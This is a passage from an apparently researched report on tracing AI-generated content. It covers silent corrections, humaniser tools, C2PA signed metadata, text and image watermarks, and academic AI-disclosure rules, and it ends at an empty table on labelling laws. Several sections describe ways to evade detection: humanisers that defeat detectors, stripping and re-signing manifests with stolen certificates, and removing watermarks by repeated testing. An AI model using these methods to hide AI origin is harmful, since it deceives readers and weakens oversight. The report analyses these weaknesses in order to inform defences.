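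The update added 32 articles to the original 131. Nineteen were from MDPI, including the 16, and eight involved changes to an article's content. The cases it describes in detail concern special issues, reviewers' names, replaced images and deleted references rather than chatbot remarks, so it doesn't show that silent removal of AI traces is growing. It does show that silent changes can leave readers without warning. Elsevier journals silently replaced images in several papers and retracted those papers only 4 to 12 months after somebody noticed the replacements.

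Tom Heyman, a methodology researcher at Leiden University, compared the silent corrections with the public ones he had studied in psychology journals. The silent changes often substantially altered a paper's content, while public notices often described changes as minor. This may partly reflect how the investigators found the cases, because a swapped image is easier to spot than an altered funding statement. Still, if journals made only trivial fixes silently, one would expect the opposite pattern.

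Aquarius's group wants publishers to log every change publicly, so that no correction can be silent. Wikipedia's public page histories already work this way, so an editor who deletes turn0search3 from an article doesn't destroy the evidence. Journals would need to keep old versions too, and would then have less reason to fear that fixing an embarrassing sentence looks like a cover-up.

### The faults that remain

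The most serious harm of removing traces is that, as Wikipedia's editors warn, an article that looks clean can discourage people from looking further. Someone who tidies an article in good faith may remove the only warning the next reader would have had.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education's staff spent far longer repairing the flagged articles than the contributors had probably spent writing them. Staff moved recent work out of public view, cut some articles down to a few sentences and proposed others for deletion. If another volunteer had first tidied the formatting, such as misplaced bullet points, staff might never have examined the articles.

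Authors can do the same thing deliberately, and Glynn expects some of them to. Proofreading away the remarks without checking the content, he writes, would "mask the symptoms while failing to treat the underlying disease". He argues that undetected papers with lightly edited chatbot text may already be common in journals, and may be just as flawed as those that still contain a knowledge-cutoff warning.

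A fever may disappear because the patient has recovered, and an article may have lost its chatbot remarks because a conscientious author checked everything. Glynn's collection can't show whether this is more common than deleting the remarks without checking the rest, because it contains only papers that kept them. Finding out would require comparing the references in three groups: papers with leftover remarks, papers without remarks that a good detector flags for AI use, and papers with no sign of AI. If the second group had nearly as many invented references as the first, the worry that removal hides unchecked work would be justified.

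The argument also implies that an honest editor should check the text before deleting a trace. In the library report, the stray code marks the sentence whose source nobody has recorded, so the officer should check that sentence before deleting the code. The button label in the *PLOS ONE* paper similarly helped investigators decide what to check.

### Tools that disguise AI text

Undetectable AI, a commercial service launched in May 2023, checks text for signs of AI and rewrites it to avoid detection, so people no longer have to find the signs themselves. Within months, researchers at Magna Græcia University in Italy found that its rewriting made AI text significantly harder for detectors to recognise.

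Another tool, Humanizer, came directly from Wikipedia's field guide. The Verge's *This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide* reports that Siqi Chen, a software developer, gave the editors' list to Claude and used it to create the add-on, which helps the chatbot avoid the listed habits. The guide describes itself as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and sends readers elsewhere for advice on style. But the list also shows people what to remove, and editors can't share it with thousands of volunteers while keeping it from toolmakers.

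A tool based on the list can remove only the habits that the editors have noticed. A humanised text might therefore fool a reader who knows the guide but still contain subtler patterns that software can measure, such as too many participial clauses.

The stronger tools seem to fool detection software as well. In Karr's tests, a humaniser cut the share of AI rewrites that Pangram caught from 64–80% to under 4%. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts with AI-edited prose, 80 from authors who wanted better English and 20 from authors who used a humaniser. At those rates, Pangram would flag 51 to 64 of the first group and about one of the second. Almost every author the editor questioned would be someone who had not tried to hide anything.

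Experienced readers may be harder to fool. In the study by Russell and colleagues, a panel of five heavy chatbot users detected AI text well even when the model had followed instructions to sound human. But a dedicated tool would probably disguise the text better than those instructions did, and few journals or schools could assemble five such readers for every text.

Older rewriting programs left traces of their own. Spinbot and similar tools changed enough words to get copied text past plagiarism checkers, and the tortured phrases they produced now help investigators find the papers. Cabanac's screening program lists more than 8,000 such phrases. Language models produce far more natural synonyms, so modern humanisers may not leave anything as obvious, but any rewriting tool with many users could overuse certain words that somebody eventually notices.

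Rewriting a false claim in a different style doesn't make it true. If the council's visits fell, "visits rose by a tenth" would still be wrong after a humaniser made the sentence livelier. Rewriting also can't add a missing fact to a cited source, so checking each claim against its source works as well on disguised text as on any other.

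## Can signed metadata and watermarks do the job better?

An officer can easily delete turn0search3 from the library report, and a humaniser can disguise the prose around it. Toolmakers have tried to create longer-lasting records of origin by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a watermark in the words or pixels. Either can show that a particular company's tool handled something, which a stock phrase cannot. But ordinary copying often destroys the signed record, and heavy editing destroys the watermark.

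### One picture from generation to posting

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies have adopted it. C2PA calls the signed record a manifest, or Content Credentials when addressing the public.

Suppose the officer asks ChatGPT for a picture of the Eastgate library to put on the report's cover. OpenAI began adding this metadata to its generated images in 2024. Its servers do roughly the following:

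1. They write assertions, which are statements about the file. One records when the software created the picture, and a field in it marks the source as generative AI.
2. They put the picture through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. The code joins the record as another assertion.
3. They gather the assertions into a claim, which includes a hash of each one.
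4. They sign the claim with a private key that only OpenAI holds, attach a certificate identifying the signer, and store everything inside the picture file.

A viewer program works backwards through these steps, checking that the signature fits the claim, that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, and that the picture still produces the recorded hash. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a site is genuine (C2PA, 2025). If someone changed the assertion from "generative AI" to "camera", its hash would no longer match the claim, and changing the claim to fit would break the signature.

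The officer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. On export, the program adds a second manifest with the crop, a new hash and its own signature, and lists the original picture as an "ingredient". Later viewers can't recheck the original hash because the uncropped picture is no longer there, so they have to trust the check that the program made and recorded when it opened the file.

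If the officer cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash would no longer match. If the officer then opened it in a program that does support the standard, the picture would get a valid new signature, but its history would have a gap where the crop took place. C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

Finally, the council posts the picture on social media. The platform usually compresses an upload into a new file, which may not include the manifest. Copying the old manifest across isn't enough, because compression changes the data and the hash no longer matches. The platform would have to add its own signed manifest, as the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) suggests.

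### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since a known signer signed it, but not that the signer told the truth. As Young and colleagues put it, trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. If the council signed a photograph with the caption "Crowds return to Eastgate", readers could be sure that the council had written the caption, even if the photograph was ten years old.

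Even an accurate record can mislead people. Suppose a resident photographs a leaking library roof, and someone who wants to discredit the photo uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky. The tool correctly records an AI edit, but a platform that reduces this record to the label "AI" will make the real leak look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing readers which part of the picture changed, along with a small copy of the original, so they can see that the leak was already there.

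The same study describes the opposite trick. An attacker generates a picture, strips its manifest and watermark, and takes a screenshot. The attacker then signs the screenshot with a certificate stolen from a device, adding an assertion that a camera took it. Viewers will accept the picture until the theft becomes known and the trust list changes.

A missing manifest shows very little, because a file can easily lose its manifest. The Decoder tested this on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the video without them. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and it doesn't want such media to be treated as second-class.

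Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures in a news feed are AI-made, and a tenth of those still have their manifests, so readers can identify 30 of them. Of the other 970 pictures, 270 are AI-made, so a missing manifest lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to 28%. If nine-tenths kept their manifests, a missing one would lower it to 4%. The system's value therefore depends on whether the companies that carry the files preserve the manifests.

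### Platforms that lose the record

In 2025 *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that the video's credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated in any way that the video was artificial, according to the copy of the story in the AI Incident Database.

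In a larger test, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a follow-up on the same platforms, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

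All five platforms had promised to label such content, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate with them. These results came from an honest user with default settings, so anyone trying to avoid a label would have avoided it at least as often. But the audits measured labels, not what happened to the manifests. A platform might read a manifest and show no label, or discard the manifest and recognise the picture by other means, and these failures need different fixes.

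### Nikon's certificates

Cameras also sign photographs, so that photographers can show they came from a real scene. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several exposures, including one from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result as authentic. Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered the flaw.

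Nikon suspended the service and later told users that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Revoking a certificate works only on sites that check whether it has been revoked. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites kept accepting Horshack's falsified images. For this reason PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that Nikon could not fully fix the problem itself. A site that did check would also reject the genuine photographs signed with those certificates.

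The cryptography worked throughout, but the camera's software had signed a false statement, and no viewer could have discovered this from the signature. Young and colleagues explain that cameras are more exposed to such problems than AI services because an AI company generates and signs a picture on its own guarded servers, while a camera's owner can experiment with it for weeks. They conclude that a conventional offline device can't give high-confidence results unless it keeps its signing keys in a protected part of its hardware.

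So "an AI made this" is currently safer to rely on than "a camera took this". That helps trace AI pictures from cooperative companies, but it doesn't help the resident with the leaking roof, who needs to prove that a photograph is real.

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark can reconnect a picture with a lost manifest. Software changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching program can read an identifying number from them even after some editing. The number points to a copy of the manifest in the company's database. C2PA calls this a durable credential.

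Young and colleagues worked out when this combination gives a reliable answer. They considered all 60 possible sets of results from checking a picture's manifest, its watermark and its fingerprint (a code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly). Only 20 justified high confidence. In all of these, either the attached manifest was valid, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash still matched the picture.

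The council's post would probably fall outside those 20. If the platform has compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match. Young and colleagues advise showing such results only to investigators, because the general public might trust them too much. This is cautious advice, since the watermark would usually identify the picture's source correctly. But a reader who relied on it couldn't tell whether somebody had since added a fire or removed a person.

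Determined people can also remove watermarks. The same study cites the winners of a 2024 removal contest, who erased nearly all the watermarks they attacked with little loss of picture quality. A public detector makes removal easier because an attacker can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. A company that wants its watermark to last therefore has a reason to limit who can use the detector.

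### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. Anthropic uses a version of it, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, and now applies it to both older and new Claude models. In August 2026 OpenAI was still marking mainly images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

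Models choose words partly at random. Anthropic's example is the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 55% chance and "grey" 45%. The watermarking software combines a secret key with the previous few words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. It then draws two candidates at the model's usual odds and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

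The two draws produce different words 49.5% of the time, and the winner then has a score of 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. When both draws produce the same word, the winner has a score of 1 half the time. Overall, 62% of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. Since the key favours "grey" as often as "overcast", the model still uses "overcast" 55% of the time over many sentences.

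A detector with the key recalculates the scores and counts the 1s. The table applies this simplified version to texts with different numbers of such open choices.

| Words with an open choice | Expected 1s in a person's text | Expected 1s in watermarked text | Chance that a person's text does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 62 | about 1 in 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | about 1 in 3 million |

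Most words in a text aren't open choices. In a sample paragraph from Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), 8 of 55 words could easily have been different. At that rate, 100 open choices take nearly 700 words. The published system gets more evidence from each word by running many rounds of the contest, so it needs less text than the table suggests. But Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings, so outsiders can't calculate how much less. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content allows for the difficulty with very short passages by applying only above 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

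### Facts, edits and translations

A watermark is weakest where accuracy matters most, because the model has little choice of words there. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica". If the model gives it a 99% chance, the two draws almost always agree, and the share of 1s rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The sentence about visitor numbers in the library report would therefore contain almost no signal, while the paragraph about a "pivotal moment" could contain plenty. Program code has the same weakness, except in comments and other places where the wording is free.

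Each score depends on the words before it, so if it depends on the four preceding words, changing one word spoils that word's score and the next four. Changing one word in ten could therefore spoil up to half of the scores. If half were spoiled, the share of 1s in the simplified example would drop from 62% to 56%, and the detector would need four times as much text to be equally sure. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the signal and a complete rewrite to remove it.

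Translation can remove a watermark or create one. If the officer had Claude write a paragraph in English and then put it through another company's translation program, every word would be new and Claude's watermark would be gone. But if a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation has as strong a watermark as a text Claude wrote from scratch, because Claude chose every word.

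Marking AI output repeats a problem with AI detectors, which flag second-language writers who polish their own work with a chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a mark doesn't show who the original author was, and that the absence of a mark doesn't rule out AI. With some older models, the watermark may also be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Detecting another company's watermark requires a different key, and someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

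A watermark is fairer than a detector to people who write without AI, because its secret key is unrelated to anyone's writing style. Someone who writes plainly or likes the word "pivotal" is no more likely to match it. The company that adds the watermark can also calculate the rate of false matches beforehand and choose a stricter cutoff to lower it, whereas a detector's maker has to estimate the rate from samples of human writing.

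ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, objects that the software will sometimes choose a less precise word because the key favours it. This can happen, but the model would sometimes have chosen that word without a key too. In the example above, the odds don't change at all. Google DeepMind's experiments also suggest that quality doesn't suffer. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind watermarked part of the Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference. Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure, and few users would notice one imprecise word in a contract, with or without a watermark.

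A more practical drawback is that most readers can't look for the mark. Anthropic lets regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations apply to use its detector, along with some businesses that have to check their own output. Someone who lives near the Eastgate library and doubts the council's report can't apply. Anthropic plans to widen access to the detector, but for files it offers a free checker that reads its signed metadata.

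### Words without a file

Signed metadata is least useful for plain text, since people often copy text without its file. The officer copied the paragraph from a web page and pasted it into the council's document, so a manifest attached to any file along the way would have stayed behind. Young and colleagues note that secure metadata covers text only inside formats that can hold it, such as Office documents and PDFs. A signature on the council's PDF could show that the council had published it, but the council's software would have no record of where the officer got the paragraph.

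C2PA has tried to solve this by hiding the manifest in the text as variation selectors, invisible characters that normally tell a program which version of the preceding character to display. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to even a short text. Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that does this, says C2PA recommends this method only where no other will work.

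Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's experts have also found that invisible control characters can interfere with searching and other processing, and have abandoned several schemes that used them. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that C2PA recommends placing the characters where they are unlikely to interfere.

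Even if Unicode allowed it, the method would work badly for ordinary writing. Correcting a comma changes the text, so its hash no longer matches. Someone who copies one paragraph may miss the hidden characters, and a website that removes unusual characters will delete them. Readers who already suspected OpenAI of hiding a watermark in a few odd spaces would probably be alarmed to find thousands of invisible characters in a paragraph.

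The stray code needs no such arrangements, because it is made of ordinary letters and numbers. The table compares what happens to the marks when the officer or someone else reuses a chatbot's text.

| What happens | Signed metadata | Text watermark | turn0search3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a paragraph from the chat window | Usually lost | Survives | Often appears at this point |
| Someone prints the report | Lost | Survives | Survives |
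| Someone quotes a single sentence | Lost, or no longer matches | Too little text to detect | Survives if it is in that sentence |
| A careful person proofreads the text | No longer matches | Usually survives in a long text | Deleted |
| Someone rewrites every sentence | No longer matches | Lost | Probably deleted |
| Who can look for it | Anyone with the software | Whoever has access to the key | Any reader |

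The code also shows which sentence to check. A watermark gives a probability for a whole passage, and the sentence containing the figure is likely to contribute least to it. An editor with only the watermark would learn that Claude had probably worked on the chapter, but not which numbers needed checking.

Watermarks work better than accidental traces when authors proofread. If the text is long enough, a detector could find a watermark even after the author had deleted all the chatbot's remarks. But it would also find one in many carefully checked papers.

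### Names, times and places in the record

A C2PA manifest can contain much more than the name of a product, including the time and place of a photograph and the photographer's name. In the World Privacy Forum study *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes people losing control of personal information and the enforced suppression of speech.

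The core C2PA standard doesn't require anyone's identity, and a separate extension lets people who want credit for their work add their names. The standard also allows redaction, in which a program deletes an assertion and records the deletion in a new manifest. In C2PA's example, somebody films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which removes the information about the person who filmed it and signs the edited version. Viewers can then rely on the organisation's signature.

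Both answers depend on how companies build their products. A 2026 report by WITNESS, a human rights group that supports provenance technology, illustrates this with an invented documentary filmmaker. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report at length. The filmmaker's editing software asks for a name, email address and country during installation, and attaches the account details to every exported file unless the user turns this off in an advanced menu. When the filmmaker anonymously sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom organisation, the file includes the filmmaker's name.

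This resembles the Copilot credit line, which also relied on a default that users hadn't noticed, but the consequences here are far worse. Researchers at a conference of SMPTE (2025), the society for film and television engineers, warned that journalists in the field could face physical danger if a manifest revealed their identity, location or equipment.

Removing the name may not be enough. In another of the seven fictional scenarios on which WITNESS based its report, an organisation documents war crimes and carefully leaves its staff's details out of the record, but uses the same software to sign other public videos under its own name. A government compares the software's signature in the two sets of files, notices that hardly anyone else in the region uses that software, and works out who filmed the war crimes. The scenarios show what the technology allows, not how often such things happen,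 but this one would need only files that are already public.

The certificate can also link files. Paquin (2026), who also co-wrote the Microsoft study, explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that pictures signed with the same certificate clearly come from the same signer, even if the certificate doesn't name anyone. Google's Pixel 10 phone avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture. Viewers then can't link two pictures, but the certificate issuer still can, and a court could order it to.

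Paquin has built prototypes that would hide the signer from the issuer as well. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that something is true without revealing the details behind it. The photographer signs a picture as usual, then replaces the signature with a proof that it was made with a valid certificate from a trusted authority. Current viewer programs would need changes to read the proof.

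Such a proof would make a case like Nikon's harder to fix. It shows that the certificate was valid when the photographer removed the identifying details. If the manufacturer later found a flaw and revoked some certificates, viewers probably couldn't tell whether an anonymous picture had relied on one of them. They would have to keep trusting all the manufacturer's anonymous pictures or reject them all, including a witness's only footage.

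Checking a picture can also expose the viewer. Depending on the software, their device may contact an outside server, which can then record who checked which picture, when and roughly where. WITNESS notes that C2PA doesn't require companies to tell viewers about this or ask their consent. Reading an accidental trace such as turn0search3 on a printed page leaves no such record.

Most of these risks fall on people who record real events and may never have used AI. Anthropic says its watermark and file credentials contain nothing about the user. A photographer has more to lose, because a signature is most convincing when it shows who took the picture, where and when. Leaving credentials off could also become risky. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of media without credentials as more pictures have them, which they say would do harm in cases such as citizens' recordings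 of atrocities. According to WITNESS, a government could, without any change to the standard, require journalists to register their identity before they can sign their work.

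## Do disclosure rules and labelling laws work?

The council officer could write "ChatGPT drafted parts of this report" on the report's first page. That sentence would survive printing and copying, and readers could find it without a key or checker, but it would be there only if the officer decided to write it.

Academic journals have the longest experience of asking people to disclose AI use. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, set out the rule that most of them now follow. As *Academ-AI* records, an AI tool cannot be an author, and authors who write with one must name it and explain how they used it. An author has to answer for the work, which a program can't do. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) lists three arguments for mandatory disclosure: it stops researchers taking credit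 for a machine's work, helps readers judge the paper, and lets editors check a submission against their own rules.

### How many authors declare AI use?

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026, is the largest test of these rules. He and Bu checked the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without a declaration. They then estimated AI use in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025 by applying Liang and colleagues' method, which fits a mixture of human and AI wording, to adjectives.

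AI use rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 for declarations of AI use and had a language model check each match. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

Their title calls this a failure of the policies, but a rule that asks authors to declare AI use isn't meant to reduce it. A more useful question is whether the policies made declarations more common. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference. The comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that disclosure rates did not differ between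 journals with and without a policy, but He and Bu's statistical test compared the growth of AI use, not disclosure rates. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before the rule existed.

He and Bu calculate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that declared it. This ratio divides an estimate of AI wording in abstracts by a count of whole papers that declared AI use. A paper in which a chatbot polished two sentences adds little to the estimate, so their sample may have had more than 40 papers with undeclared AI use for each one that declared it.

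However, their sample probably missed many declarations, because it came from freely downloadable copies, which are mostly open-access. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew 12,866 engineering articles at random, including many that only subscribers can read, and read every document that his search flagged. No article from before ChatGPT declared AI help with the writing, but 1.1% did in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most of the declarations came from Elsevier, where 7.0% of the 2025 articles had one, against 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration with its own place in the manuscript, which probably explains the difference.

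In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) counted declarations of AI use at EMNLP, a language technology conference, and ICLR, a machine learning conference. ICLR made an AI-use section compulsory for 2027, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read that section in 160 submissions for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*.

| Papers | Share declaring AI help |
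|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles from 2025, without Elsevier | 1.3% |
| Elsevier's engineering articles from 2025 | 7.0% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |
| 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 | 159 of 160 |

The remaining ICLR 2027 paper mentioned AI only as part of its research method. None of the 160 reported using no AI.

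Much of the rise down the table must come from differences between fields and years. People who build language models are less likely to be embarrassed about using one, and AI use has grown. Comparing Elsevier with the other engineering publishers is fairer because the field and year are the same. In that comparison, having a dedicated place for the declaration was associated with about five times as many declarations. Asking everyone a direct question seems to work much better than putting a sentence in the instructions to authors. But even 7% is far below actual use. In an August 2025 Wiley survey that Cokyasar cites, 84% of researchers said they used AI in their work.

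### What the declarations leave out

An honest declaration of AI use can still be of little help to readers. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to declare AI use for 21 research tasks. Respondents wanted to know when AI had generated data, developed a theory or proposed a hypothesis, especially if people had supervised it loosely. They cared least about titles, reference formatting and editing for readability. Mohapatra and Pruthi also collected 13,867 statements, which mostly covered polishing text and editing code. Respondents expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work too, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements didn't mention responsibility.

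Disclosure statements are vague partly because the rules are. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a policy on declaring AI use, and most of these policies closely followed a professional society's. None of the societies specified which details a statement should contain, so authors can word theirs vaguely. Leysen and colleagues found statements that AI had been used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting commas or drafting the argument.

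It is also unclear where AI use begins. A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article had used voice recognition software for years because of a disability, and would resent having to list it alongside ChatGPT. Hosseini et al. would make declarations of AI writing help voluntary. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) also says authors need not declare using AI for drafting, editing or translation. It proposes a statement in which authors take full responsibility for the data and analysis and confirm that AI did not replace their judgement.

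Glynn wants the opposite. He told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. He is right that the exemption gives careless authors an easy excuse. But if nearly every paper declares AI help, as at ICLR, a bare declaration no longer distinguishes one paper from another. A declaration for the library report would help most if it covered the visitor figures, for example with a note that the officer had checked them against the branches' own counts. A general promise of responsibility is less informative because careless authors can sign it as easily as careful ones, though it does make excuses harder afterwards.

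### The penalty for admitting it

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know the rules or can't tell whether they cover their use of AI. Others may fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable, even though more than 90% of 5,229 academics in a *Nature* survey accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026).

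*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, run by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

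In an experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and saw a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who hadn't heard about ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63% of the time.

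People who knew the director had used ChatGPT found his way of working less typical, and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that the surprise comes first and prompts the harsher judgements. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Their experiment didn't establish that order, because they measured these opinions without varying them separately. Most people also expect a manager to take personal trouble over a dismissal letter, so the result may exaggerate the penalty for admitting to AI help with a report on libraries.

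The penalty is smaller when people judge a text instead of a person. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants (abstract reproduced in Lewis, *Selling Advice*, 2026). Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers learned that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

The amount of detail in a declaration also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers trusted articles less when they came with a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, but not when they came with a one-line disclosure. Both versions made readers more likely to check the sources, and the detailed one had the larger effect. If the library report contains an unchecked figure, the council's readers need to do that extra checking, so some loss of trust may be acceptable. About two-thirds of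 the participants still preferred the detailed version.

Scientists don't always react badly to disclosure. Leysen and colleagues describe a study in which machine learning experts read three versions of an abstract, one written by people, one edited by AI and one generated by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited one.

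Leysen's team tested AI reviewers, since conferences now use AI in peer review. They took 150 real ICLR submissions and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the AI-use statement. Six AI models then wrote or scored 23,652 reviews. Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three marked papers down significantly when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

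In a simulated conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers, those agent penalties raised an otherwise accepted paper's risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points. The simulation assumed that a single AI reviewer decides and that only one paper admits to using an agent, conditions no real conference would match. Authors who expect such a penalty could avoid it by softening their wording. Most real statements already describe the AI as having "assisted", even where it ran experiments, and the agent statement in the test was blunter than nearly all of them.

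### Would enforcement make honesty normal?

Glynn thinks journals can overcome this reluctance as they did with conflicts of interest. Scientists with financial ties to a company once had reason to hide them, since a competing interest could disqualify their work. Over recent decades, journals and research bodies moved to a system in which researchers routinely declare their interests, editors take account of them, and hiding one is a serious offence. Glynn rejects He and Bu's description of silence as a "cautious approach", telling Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie."

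The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) also compares AI disclosure to declaring conflicts of interest and funding. The comparison shows how a declaration can lose its stigma, since nobody now assumes that a paper is fraudulent because a drug company paid for it. It is less useful for catching people who don't disclose. A payment leaves records with the company and the bank, and US drug companies must report payments to doctors in a public database. Journals have no such records to check for chatbot use, and a proofread paper may show no sign of it.

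An author who thinks only of reputation gains from declaring AI use only if the chance of exposure is high enough. Suppose that declaring it lowers readers' trust by 16%, as it did for the professor, and that exposure by someone else lowers it by 40%, an invented figure. Staying silent is then better unless the chance of exposure is above 40%, because 16 is 40% of 40. If exposure also brought a retraction or a ban, which the author counted as a 100% loss, declaring would be better once the chance passed 16%. Journals seldom acted even on the papers in Glynn's collection, which had visible traces, so the real chance for a careful author must be tiny. arXiv's year-long ban increases the penalty for exposure, but only for people whose papers still show that they didn't check them.

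*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) compares the result of penalising disclosure to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If authors who disclose AI use are penalised and those who stay silent aren't, honest authors have a reason to stop disclosing, and voluntary disclosure never becomes standard practice. Schilke and Reimann reach a similar conclusion and recommend that anyone who makes disclosure compulsory should also enforce it firmly, so that the people who comply aren't the only ones penalised. Peer reviewers are in a worse position than authors, because where a journal forbids them to use AI, they can't disclose having used it without admitting a breach.

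Gray also concluded that voluntary disclosure was not keeping pace with use, and called for publishers to make it mandatory. Most already had on paper, though some rules are weaker. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing encourages authors to be transparent. ICLR's experience suggests a remedy that takes less effort than detection. If every author must fill in a section on AI use, nobody stands out by admitting it, and anyone who hides it has to write a false statement instead of just omitting the disclosure.

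### What the laws cover

Journals depend on authors to be honest about their use of AI. Most labelling laws put the duty on the companies that make or distribute AI content, which are fewer than authors and easier to fine.

| Law | State in December 2026 | Content covered | Does it reach accidental traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
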